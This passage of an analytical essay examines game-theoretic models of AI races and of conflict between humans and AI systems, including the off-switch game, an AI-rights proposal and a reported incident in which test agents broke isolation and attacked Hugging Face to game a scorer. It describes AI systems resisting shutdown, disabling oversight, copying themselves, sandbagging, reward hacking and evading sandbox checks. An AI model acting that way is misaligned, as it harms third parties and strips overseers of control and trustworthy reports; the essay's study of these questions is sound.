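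The game becomes a stag hunt only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5, arguing that cooperation and deterrence would make a mutual pause safer. An advocate of racing could fairly object that this assumes the cooperation works, which was the point in dispute. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt without that assumption. A country that races alone also has less time for precautions, so the dangers that lowered P should lower T as well. And if the winner can't dominate the loser, pausing alone should be worth more than 0. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, and these two changes would produce an order that supports their case better than their final matrix does.

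The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues allows for both views of the race. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it connects the race models with the trust-dilemma models by including returns on investment before AGI arrives and beliefs about costs and timelines. The threat of sabotage can be added to the model as a reduction in the payoff from accelerating. In the earlier example, accelerating improved a country's expected share of the prize by 2.4. Suppose accelerating also lowers both countries' payoffs by 1, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If a country that accelerates expected to lose more than 1.4 to sabotage, the game would become a stag hunt. If it expected to lose more than 2.4, the baseline pace would be dominant.

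### How racing makes a rival race

Even in a stag hunt, a country that is certain its rival will race may have to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They think a country's decision affects its rival's. By racing, it can convince the rival that a mutual pause is out of reach and that racing is the only way to avoid being dominated. In a stag hunt, a public commitment to winning could therefore be enough to start a race that neither side wanted. A country that holds back can still offer an agreement or threaten sabotage.

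This argument is strongest if the race has not yet begun. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought it had not, citing low government investment and the free movement of talent between labs and countries. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. The two papers share two authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

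Advocates of racing argue that speed need not sacrifice safety, because researchers may need powerful AI systems to learn how to control them, and could use those systems to do part of the work. In that case, slowing down would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

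Aschenbrenner's response is that the United States should build a lead large enough to let it pause, so that it could "cash in" part of that lead, in words Rendall and colleagues quote, to spend more time on safety. They object that he assumes China would not attack preventively and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, although the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be under control. A lead large enough to allow more time for safety also gives a rival the most reason to attack. An advocate of racing could reply that an attack is unlikely because foreign officials don't take superintelligence seriously. But then those officials are probably not racing to build it, and the need for a large lead is less clear.

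Rendall and colleagues favor cooperation on safety research and say that even a country working alone should share what it learns about controlling AI. They compare this to the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. In the running example, if both sides are going to race, cutting the chance of losing control from 20% to 5% reduces each side's expected loss from 1.80 to 0.45. But it also turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, so a pause that might have held at 20% would need enforcement at 5%.

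## Humans and AI systems as opposing players

Companies and states had rivals before they had AI, but an AI system starts with no history of rivalry with people, and its developer is trying to make it helpful. Anyone who uses game theory to model the system as an opponent therefore has to explain why the system's payoffs would conflict with people's and why the two sides could not settle the conflict peacefully.

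### Why an AI system might resist

The usual explanation for why AI systems would oppose humans is instrumental convergence, the idea that many different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources. A system trying to cure a disease or win at chess would do better with more computing power, and it couldn't do either if it were shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

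This argument does not assume that an AI system wants power for its own sake, although the psychologist Steven Pinker has accused people who fear AI of projecting human psychology onto it. A system could be indifferent to its own survival and still avoid a shutdown that would leave its task unfinished.

The strength of a system's incentive to resist depends on what it expects. Suppose it will finish its task unless people shut it down, and that if it resists, they will stop it if they notice and fail if they don't. If cooperating carries a 10% risk of shutdown, resisting gives it a better chance of finishing only if people are less than 10% likely to notice. If that risk is 90%, resisting is better at any chance of detection below 90%. A system with a small task and tolerant supervisors has little reason to resist.

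In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models then made deliberate mistakes, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves elsewhere. In at least one of the studies, the goals tested came from the models' instructions, so that study is better evidence that a goal can lead to resistance than that training will produce goals nobody wanted. To support the second claim, Salib and Goldstein point out that developers instill goals only indirectly, by rewarding behavior. In a boat-racing game, for example, an AI system rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

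### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether a different kind of goal would remove the incentive to resist. In their off-switch game, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human either allow the action or switch the robot off.

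Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to an action being worth 2 to the human and 0.2 to it being worth −3, and the human knows which value is correct.

| The robot | Good action (80%) | Bad action (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 2 | −3 | 1.0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to an unerring human | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops only the bad action. If U is the action's value to the human, the gain over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of

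E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0).

These are the expected benefit of good actions, here 1.6, and the expected harm of bad ones, here 0.6. The gain is therefore 0.6, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both kinds of action are possible. This is an example of the general result in decision theory that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off on average.

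Deferring helps the robot only if the human's decision carries information, though. If the human presses the switch at random half the time, deferring is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better to act. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth 1.6 − 2.2ε, which falls below 1.0 once ε exceeds about 27%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who errs less often when more is at stake. In one version of the example, deferring remains better until the human wrongly stops the good action about 30% of the time and wrongly allows the bad one about 21% of the time.

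A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Deferring is best if the human errs less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 27% |
| 95% | 7% |
| 99% | 1.5% |

This is reasonable if the confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger is that a robot may be overconfident. If it estimates a 99% chance that its action is good when the true chance is 80%, and the human errs 5% of the time, it acts without deferring and gets an average payoff of 1.0, when deferring would have averaged about 1.5.

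### Why deference is not guaranteed

The philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* why an AI system might not defer to humans. First, it might not value learning. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to turn down free information, but some other rules for handling risk allow an agent to do so. Second, the system might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

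A defender of the off-switch game can answer the point about learning in the simplest case, where the human never errs. Deferring is then at least as good as acting, whether the action turns out to be good or bad, so the robot's preference for deferring does not depend on its attitude to risk. But this answer fails once the human can make mistakes, and Neth's other point then applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already conceded that the human must not be too irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends their solution to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and so specifies when deference fails. None of these results lets a developer guarantee that a system's beliefs will stay in the range where it defers.

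*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that an earlier reformulation of the problem left out the robot's learning about human preferences. It recasts the problem as a signalling game, in which one player's behavior gives the other evidence about something it cannot observe.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI system helping a perfectly rational human sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, because each side may know things the other doesn't. In an invented example, an assistant knows which of two updates it is about to install, and the human knows which of two machines will receive it, but neither can tell the other. Update 1 is worth 3 on machine A and −1 on machine B. Update 2 is worth −3 on A and 2 on B. All four combinations are equally likely.

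If the assistant always asks permission, the human can't tell which update the request concerns. The human's best policy is then to allow updates only on machine B, which is worth 0.25 on average. The pair does better if the assistant installs update 1 without asking and asks only about update 2. Any request must then concern update 2, which the human allows only on machine B, and the average rises to 1. The assistant bypasses the human half the time, which benefits the human but might be hard for an outside observer to distinguish from disobedience.

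All these models assume that the AI system aims to serve the human. If it has a different aim, the human's decision to switch it off may be excellent evidence of what the human wants but still give the system no reason to accept being switched off.

### Mutual attack

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, assume AI systems whose goals already conflict with people's and that can anticipate what people will do. They also assume the systems are moderately powerful, meaning roughly as capable as humans, give or take a wide margin. People could simply turn off weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from people.

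Salib and Goldstein treat all people as one player and all AI systems as the other. People attack by shutting AI systems down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AI systems attack by preventing people from pursuing their own goals. Each side can instead ignore the other. Salib and Goldstein's matrix lists the AI systems' payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
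| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model humans and AI systems as players in a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is mutual attack. A side that attacks alone does better than it would if neither attacked (T > R), because it gets to use the resources the loser would have consumed. They also assume that attacking is easier than defending, so a side does better when both attack than when it is caught unprepared (P > S).

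People's reason to attack an AI system is mostly commercial. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than a replacement with 80% overlap, and the law lets owners delete their software. The company that owns the system gets the benefit of shutting it down but shares the risk of retaliation with anyone who might take the company's side in a conflict. An AI system that expects to be shut down therefore has reason to strike first.

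In a game with only two moves, however, routine retraining and a war for control of the world count as the same action. Salib and Goldstein justify this by arguing that a partial attack invites a counterattack, so either side would try to disable the other permanently. That is plausible between evenly matched enemies, but companies have retrained and retired many models without having to plan for a counterattack.

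Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the game could instead be a stag hunt or chicken. If a war would destroy so much that the winner got only 2,500, for example, the game would be a stag hunt. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to solve. Its difficulty makes it a good test for a remedy but isn't evidence that conflict is the default.

### Which rights would help

If people already intend to shut the AI system down, threatening to punish it for bad behavior won't deter it, because punishment can't make it worse off. Salib and Goldstein therefore look for rights that would give it something to lose.

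Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be arbitrarily deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make the AI system work for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better, which transfers an amount t from people to the system. The system prefers obeying to fighting if t exceeds P − S, which is 1,000. People prefer using the system to leaving it alone if t is below T − R, which is 2,000. Salib and Goldstein use a transfer of 1,500, which gives the system 1,500 and people 3,500, and both sides keep the peace.

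This peace is fragile. If attacking alone is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer works, because it would have to be both above 1,000 and below 999. The arrangement also keeps people safe only while they exploit the system, because a system they left alone would do better by attacking. And people have no obvious way to promise that they will still respect the right in ten years.

Salib and Goldstein propose contract rights instead, along with rights to own property and to sue for basic wrongs, since a contract is worth little to a party that can't keep what it earns. They note that corporations already have such rights, and they extend the comparison to nation-states in a summary for the Institute for Law & AI. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue. But people and AI systems could make many small bargains, such as trading computing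 power for a cancer treatment, and a war would end all of them.

Trade raises the payoff from peace in the matrix. If it adds more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000, peace is worth more than a successful attack, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium because ignoring an attacker still yields 0. Ignoring becomes risk dominant, meaning the better choice when neither side knows what the other will do, only if trade adds more than 3,000. If trade is worth 100 a year to each side, both need to expect more than 20 years of it for peace to be an equilibrium, and more than 30 for ignoring to be risk dominant.

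Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage to argue that an advanced AI system would need something from people for that long. Suppose an AI system can earn $1,000 an hour from research and is also faster at bookkeeping than any accountant. Each hour it spent on bookkeeping would cost it $1,000 in research income, so it gains by paying a person less than that to do the same work. Trade can therefore benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, but this doesn't show that trade is worth more to the AI system than the land, energy and computers it could take from people, which is the comparison needed for the matrix.

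Property would also give the AI system something courts could take away, so ordinary penalties might then deter it. But a system could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think the incentive to keep trading makes this less dangerous than it sounds, though they say these rights would not solve every problem.

### Bargaining before a war

Goldstein has also applied the bargaining theory of war to this conflict, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars between states. Its premise is that wars are costly, so some peaceful division should leave both sides better off than fighting, and it is used to study what stops them from agreeing on one.

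Suppose people and an AI system are dividing something worth 10. The AI system has a 30% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 2 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI system expects 3 − 2 = 1 from a war, and people expect 7 − 2 = 5. Both prefer any peaceful split that gives the AI system between 1 and 5.

Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. If the AI system in the example believes it would win 80% of the time, it demands at least 6, but people will concede at most 5.

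He also expects the commitment problem that can lead states into preventive war, because an AI system's power can grow quickly. If the system's chance of winning will soon rise from 30% to 90%, it could demand at least 7 of the 10 after that rise, leaving people with 3 or less. If most of what is at stake lies in the future, people do better by fighting now, when they can expect 5.

Trade can help by giving both sides more to lose from war. If war would also make each side lose 3 in trade, the stronger AI system would settle for 4. That would leave people up to 6, while fighting now would be worth only 2 to them. But this works only while the AI system expects to keep needing the trade. If it will soon have no use for people, the commitment problem returns.

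### Goals, power and promises

War is a real option for both sides only if they are fairly evenly matched. In the bargaining example, an AI system with less than a 20% chance of winning expects to lose more than it gains from war, even if people give it nothing, and the same is true for people if the system's chance is above 80%. Salib and Goldstein think present systems are too weak to gain from war. They expect a long period in which the two sides are fairly evenly matched, but if AI capabilities grow quickly, that period may be shorter than the decades of trade their solution seems to need.

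A system also needs goals that last. Developers often retrain and replace their models, and a model can behave differently when its instructions change. A version that signed a contract might no longer exist when the work was due, and payment might not serve its successor's goals. Governments can make only slightly more reliable promises, since a legislature that grants AI systems property rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein answer that changing the law is slow and needs wide agreement, so most people will keep enforcing existing rules. This is a fair answer for ordinary disputes, but it is less reassuring in an emergency when people fear for their lives.

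Finally, the matrix has only one AI player, although there are many AI systems. Salib and Goldstein suggest that if the first human-level system ran as millions of copies that had identical goals and could coordinate, the copies would in effect be a single decision-maker. An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about how copies of a current model behave together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

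OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each working on its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

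Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, so they looked for ways to cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly interested in how the test's automated scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer in their reasoning and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. An AI-assisted analysis labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions as the main motive for about 30%, though METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

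The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating, so they tried to outwit it. OpenAI had not included any such check.

This is good evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents pursued credentials, computing resources and allies in order to pass a test. Nothing METR reports suggests that they wanted power for its own sake or meant to harm people. One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. A commenter suggested that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task. These views are compatible, since instrumental convergence predicts that a capable system trying very hard at an ordinary task may act this way.

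This is weaker evidence that present systems are players in a game against people. The agents often planned around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by humans. They also did not place a high value on their own continued operation. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs or make them fail their tasks, so that the other agents could learn something useful. This is consistent with Omohundro's view that survival is only a means to a goal, but not with a model in which every AI system resists being shut down.

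The agents behaved neither like 1,200 selfish players nor like a single player. Any agent could use what the group discovered, so a selfish one would have left the risky work to others, but METR saw no such free riding. Yet the agents had different tasks, got in each other's way and pressed reluctant members to keep their promises. One abandoned an experiment because it judged the risk to its own task greater than the benefit. Another refused to join the attack on the grounds that the attack was malicious. Copies of the same model can evidently cooperate on a large scale without being told to. However, OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and METR did not investigate whether this explains their behavior.

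Several of the agents most willing to take risks believed they had already ruined their own chance of passing, which fits Salib and Goldstein's claim that threats don't deter a system with nothing to lose. But the contract rights they propose can prevent a conflict only over things the other side is willing to trade, and the agents wanted a pass they had not earned, which no honest developer would trade.

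People also regained control without a war. Most of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts. Instances of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's account of it was misleading.

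## What a game model needs before it explains or predicts

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR could search the agents' transcripts for evidence of their goals. Nobody has a record like that for the heads of AI companies or governments, so anyone who models a race between them has to infer or assume their payoffs. Philosophers of science have long asked how much such a model can explain.

Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, argue that a game explains an event only if it identifies the event's causes. Someone who says that two companies race because they are in a prisoner's dilemma is claiming that the companies' options, payoffs, beliefs and rationality together produced the race, and that changing one of these would have changed the outcome. A price war between two gas stations resembles a prisoner's dilemma in some respects but not others,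 so anyone who uses the game to explain it must show that the differences don't matter. Northcott and Alexandrova accept simplified models in principle, as long as the assumptions are close enough to the truth for the model's purpose.

JSTOR reportedly holds almost 16,000 articles on the prisoner's dilemma published since 1960. Very few examine a real event in detail, and the most famous of those is about the First World War.

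### Truces in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front often avoided killing each other, for example by holding their fire at mealtimes, although their commanders tried to stop this. In 1984 the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that the units facing each other were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Much of the evidence fits his account. Soldiers retaliated in a limited way when the other side broke a truce. They showed how well they could shoot by firing at a harmless barn, and experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules. The truces collapsed after headquarters began to order frequent raids, which soldiers could not fake because each raid had to produce prisoners or casualties.

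Northcott and Alexandrova compare this account with Axelrod's main source, a 1980 history by Tony Ashworth, and find that the account leaves out most of what needs explaining. Soldiers typically retaliated with three times the force of the original breach. If both sides had played tit for tat, nobody would have broken a truce, but breaches were common, and soldiers had to develop ways of calming things down afterwards. Above all, Ashworth estimated that truces existed only about a quarter of the time. The prisoner's dilemma does not explain why the rest of the front kept fighting. Ashworth's explanation is that truces formed overwhelmingly between non-elite units, whose attitudes and incentives differed from those of elite units.

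A repeated prisoner's dilemma is compatible with both the quiet and the violent sectors because it has many equilibria, including one in which both sides always fight. A defender of Axelrod could point this out, but having so many equilibria makes the theory compatible with almost anything. Northcott and Alexandrova remark that the events of the war are also consistent with the law of gravity, which doesn't explain them.

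Northcott and Alexandrova may be too dismissive about the raids, which provide the kind of causal evidence they ask for. By ordering raids, commanders removed a condition on which cooperation depended, and cooperation stopped. Their better argument is that nobody needed the model to see this, since many soldiers predicted before the policy began that raids would end the truces.

People in the AI industry also already understand the logic of their situation. The employees who signed the July letter didn't need a payoff matrix to describe the pressure to keep up with rivals. Calling that pressure a prisoner's dilemma adds something only if it leads to a new claim that somebody can check. Some formal models do lead to such claims. Few people would have guessed, for instance, that developers might take more risks when they know more about each other's progress.

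Northcott and Alexandrova admit that one case doesn't prove much, so they also look at other fields. They quote two biologists who wrote in 1995 that nobody had found cooperation between unrelated animals in a situation known to have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. The one exception they mention is a later study of a virus. International relations scholars moved to bargaining models, which they can build to fit a particular negotiation.

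### Fables and credible worlds

The economist Ariel Rubinstein accepts that models explain and predict little, but still values them. In *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist* (2006) he compares a model to a fable. A reader can take a lesson from a fable without believing that animals talk, and testing a fable against data would be odd. The lesson of the race matrix is that people can all end up with a result none of them wanted.

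This is a good defense of the matrix, but it doesn't extend to models with numerical results. If someone recommends a common rule on speed because it makes catastrophe much less likely in Gan's model, they are treating the model as more than a fable.

Robert Sugden, another economist, thinks that models can support conclusions about the real world. His *Credible Worlds* (2000) discusses Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbors resemble them. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighborhoods. The checkerboard is an imaginary city, but a credible one, because its residents behave as real people might. If many such cities become segregated, we can reasonably suspect that the same process operates in real ones. This is like generalizing from cities we have visited to one we haven't, and the inference is stronger the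 more alike the imaginary and real cities are.

In several quite different models, competition reduces safety. Developers calculate an equilibrium in Armstrong and colleagues' model, copy whoever is doing well in Han and colleagues' model, and divide a fixed pool of resources in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. On Sugden's view, the agreement between these models is better evidence than any one of them. But all three assume that coming first is rewarded and that precautions reduce speed, so their agreement can't support those two assumptions.

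A model can also be useful by showing that something is possible when somebody has denied it. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues refutes the claim that executives who build AI can't sincerely believe it could be catastrophic, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* refutes the claim that no self-interested state would ever accept a moratorium. Northcott and Alexandrova hold that insight without explanation has no independent value, except perhaps as a guide to research. Refuting a claim of impossibility seems to be another exception, though it doesn't show how common such cases are.

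### What worked in spectrum auctions

Northcott and Alexandrova mention the design of spectrum auctions as a case in which theory may have guided useful work. In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began auctioning radio licenses. A license was often worth more to a company that also won neighboring ones, and no theorem showed how best to sell such licenses. Economists including Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed that companies bid on all the licenses at once over many rounds, and that bidders who held back should lose some of their right to bid later. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested rules and software on volunteers who bid for real money.

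New Zealand had relied more heavily on theory. In 1990 it sold licenses by sealed bids, with the winner paying the second-highest bid. Under this rule, bidding what a license is worth to you is a dominant strategy. That theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee the seller a good price. Some licenses attracted few serious bidders, and the government had set no minimum price. The economist John McMillan reported that one company bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6.

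Auction designers write the rules, bidders mostly care about money, and a failed design can be replaced before the next sale. In an AI race, nobody writes the rules, the payoffs include power and survival, and a catastrophe may leave no second attempt. An agreement to slow down is more like an auction, because negotiators choose the rules and can test them. For example, governments could pay volunteers to try to cheat an inspection scheme before relying on it. Game theory may therefore be more useful for designing an agreement than for predicting what happens without one.

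### What anyone has measured

Five quantities largely determine the results of AI race models, and the evidence for them is thin.

| Quantity | Values in the models | What anyone has measured | How far estimates differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's prize | Gan: half of what the labs stand to gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*: an advantage of 0.7 or 1 | Not the prize itself. Epoch AI, a research organization, measures how long models lead | Leads have lasted a median of seven weeks and at most 352 days |
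| Safety-speed trade-off | Armstrong and colleagues: each unit of safety costs a unit of capability. Gan: labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety | No general measurement of the time lost. The AI Futures Project has judged how much a safety regime would help | From a pure cost to thezvi's view that more safety would be profitable |
| q, the risk of losing control | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*: 15%. Gan: 25% or 75% for the whole race | Surveys of researchers' opinions, mostly about broader outcomes | A median of about 5% for extinction, and higher figures for other bad outcomes |
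| Enmity | Armstrong and colleagues: anything from 0 to 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues: 0.9 in one example | No direct measurement | The full range |
| How well rivals see each other | From no information to full information | Epoch AI scores released models, but not most internal ones | Two estimates from 2026 disagree about which model led |

The best evidence on q is a survey of over 2,700 researchers, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites in support of its 15%. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, so the median answer was about 10% at most. The paper also cites an older survey that put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes, a wider category, at 31%. Such questions also cover several kinds of disaster and many possible futures, whereas q is only the chance that, if somebody builds superintelligence,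 that builder loses control of it.

This uncertainty is large enough to change the game. With the payoffs from the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game becomes a stag hunt at q = 10%, and pausing becomes risk dominant at about 18%. Estimates of q fall on both sides of each threshold. The thresholds also depend on the essay's assumption that losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good.

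For the safety-speed trade-off, it is uncertain even whether slowing down raises or lowers the risk. In Gan's model, a slower pace gives safety researchers more time, but it also exposes people to dangerous systems for longer at each level of capability. A year of safety research at the assumed rate reduces the danger at every later level by about 64%. If the research achieved nothing, slowing down would increase the risk.

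Gan takes that rate from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which independent risk assessments and a government limit on risk lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. He represents this as a 12-month pause. If the forecasters had chosen 50% instead of 40%, even the most intense contest for the prize wouldn't make his labs race as fast as he assumes. Gan varies his numbers to see which results hold, which shows how much a result depends on a particular number but not whether that number is right.

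Enmity is hard to separate from the prize. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives a state that loses safely 1 − a, where a is the winner's advantage. This term combines hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win becomes a military advantage. A treaty might share the benefits without making the governments less hostile, so a policymaker would want to know how much each of the three contributes.

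One could try to infer enmity from behavior, concluding that companies that race must care a great deal about winning. Many economists define preferences this way, as whatever a person's choices reveal. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that the result must still correctly predict what would happen under other conditions. Enmity inferred from the race can't also explain the race, but it could be tested on a new case, such as how the same companies act when a rival stops.

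Rivals can compare their models using public benchmarks, and Epoch's index combines over 50 of these into one score. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0, with margins of error of several points. In the public-information case of Armstrong and colleagues, every team knows who leads and by how much. Both this case and their private-information case assume that each team knows its own capability exactly. Real developers have inside knowledge of their own models, but probably not exact knowledge, so they may know less about the gap than either case suggests.

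### How long a lead lasts

If AI development offers a single prize, somebody eventually wins it and the contest ends. So far, no lead has ended the contest. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, becoming the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median lead was about seven weeks, and none had reached 100 days.

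The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. But Epoch counted changes in the leading model, including those where a company's new model replaced its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was ahead for over six months. On Epoch's scores, three more OpenAI models led in succession from June 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November, 161 days later. Epoch also counts any increase in the estimated score as a new lead, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

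Followers have stayed fairly close to the leading AI models. The best models that anyone can download have been an estimated four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). The gap between the United States and China is larger. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

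Competition between companies in these years therefore doesn't look much like a race for one prize. GPT-4's lead was close to the one to three years that Aschenbrenner thinks could be militarily decisive, but rivals still caught up. Han and colleagues' model of a long race may fit better, because developers in it earn most of their income during the race and safe ones tend to do well. However, the index doesn't measure income, and a company could profit from a lead long after losing first place. Between the two countries, the data show a lasting lead that has not yet decided the competition.

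### A decisive lead still to come

Defenders of the single-prize premise can reply that they never expected GPT-4 to end the contest. They expect a lead to become decisive once AI systems do most AI research, because the leader's systems will then speed up the development of their successors.

Gan's model illustrates how this could happen. Its capability index runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. At full speed, the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If a rival follows the same path seven weeks behind, the gap between the two under Gan's formulas is 0.02 when the rival starts and 0.35 when the leader finishes. A seven-week lead could matter much more in such a period than it did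 in 2025.

This is a reasonable reply, but its defenders can make it impossible to refute by dismissing every lead that rivals overcome as too early. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what they expect. If automated research favors the leader, the leading company should pull further ahead as it automates more of its work. The reply would gain support if one company stayed ahead through several generations of models and its lead, measured in months, kept growing. Evidence against it would be several rivals still only weeks behind a year after AI systems began doing nearly all the research at the top company.

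The short leads of 2024 to 2026 are weak evidence against this reply, because people still did much of the research. The lag of downloadable models grew from three months in Epoch's October 2025 estimate to four in 2026. That increase is consistent with the reply, but one month is too small a change to support a conclusion. A faster leader's advantage also may not last if followers catch up mainly by copying, because it gives them more to copy.

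The race to AGI may also have no finish line. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an "illusion" in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy. If no definite threshold separates AGI from earlier systems, a model with many smaller prizes would describe the competition better than a model with a single prize.

A model used to advise a government on whether to race has to be right that a lead in AI will be decisive, because racing for a lead that isn't decisive would be a serious mistake. But a model can explain why a company races even if that premise is false, since the company may race because it believes it. The relevant evidence for that explanation is what developers say, spend and give up, rather than capability scores.

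## Experiments with people and language models

Experimenters can set the payoffs for volunteers or language models and watch what they do, which isn't possible with real AI developers. These experiments test whether players respond to the incentives of a race as the theory assumes. They can't show that real developers face those incentives, because the experimenters chose the incentives themselves.

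### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play a game based on the model in which developers copy success. The participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technological race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 units and Safe paid 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

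Choosing Unsafe put the winner at risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Participants who finished behind could not suffer a setback.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

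Adding up the payoffs over a race of average length makes the first of these results more surprising. The table compares players who always choose Safe with players who always choose Unsafe.

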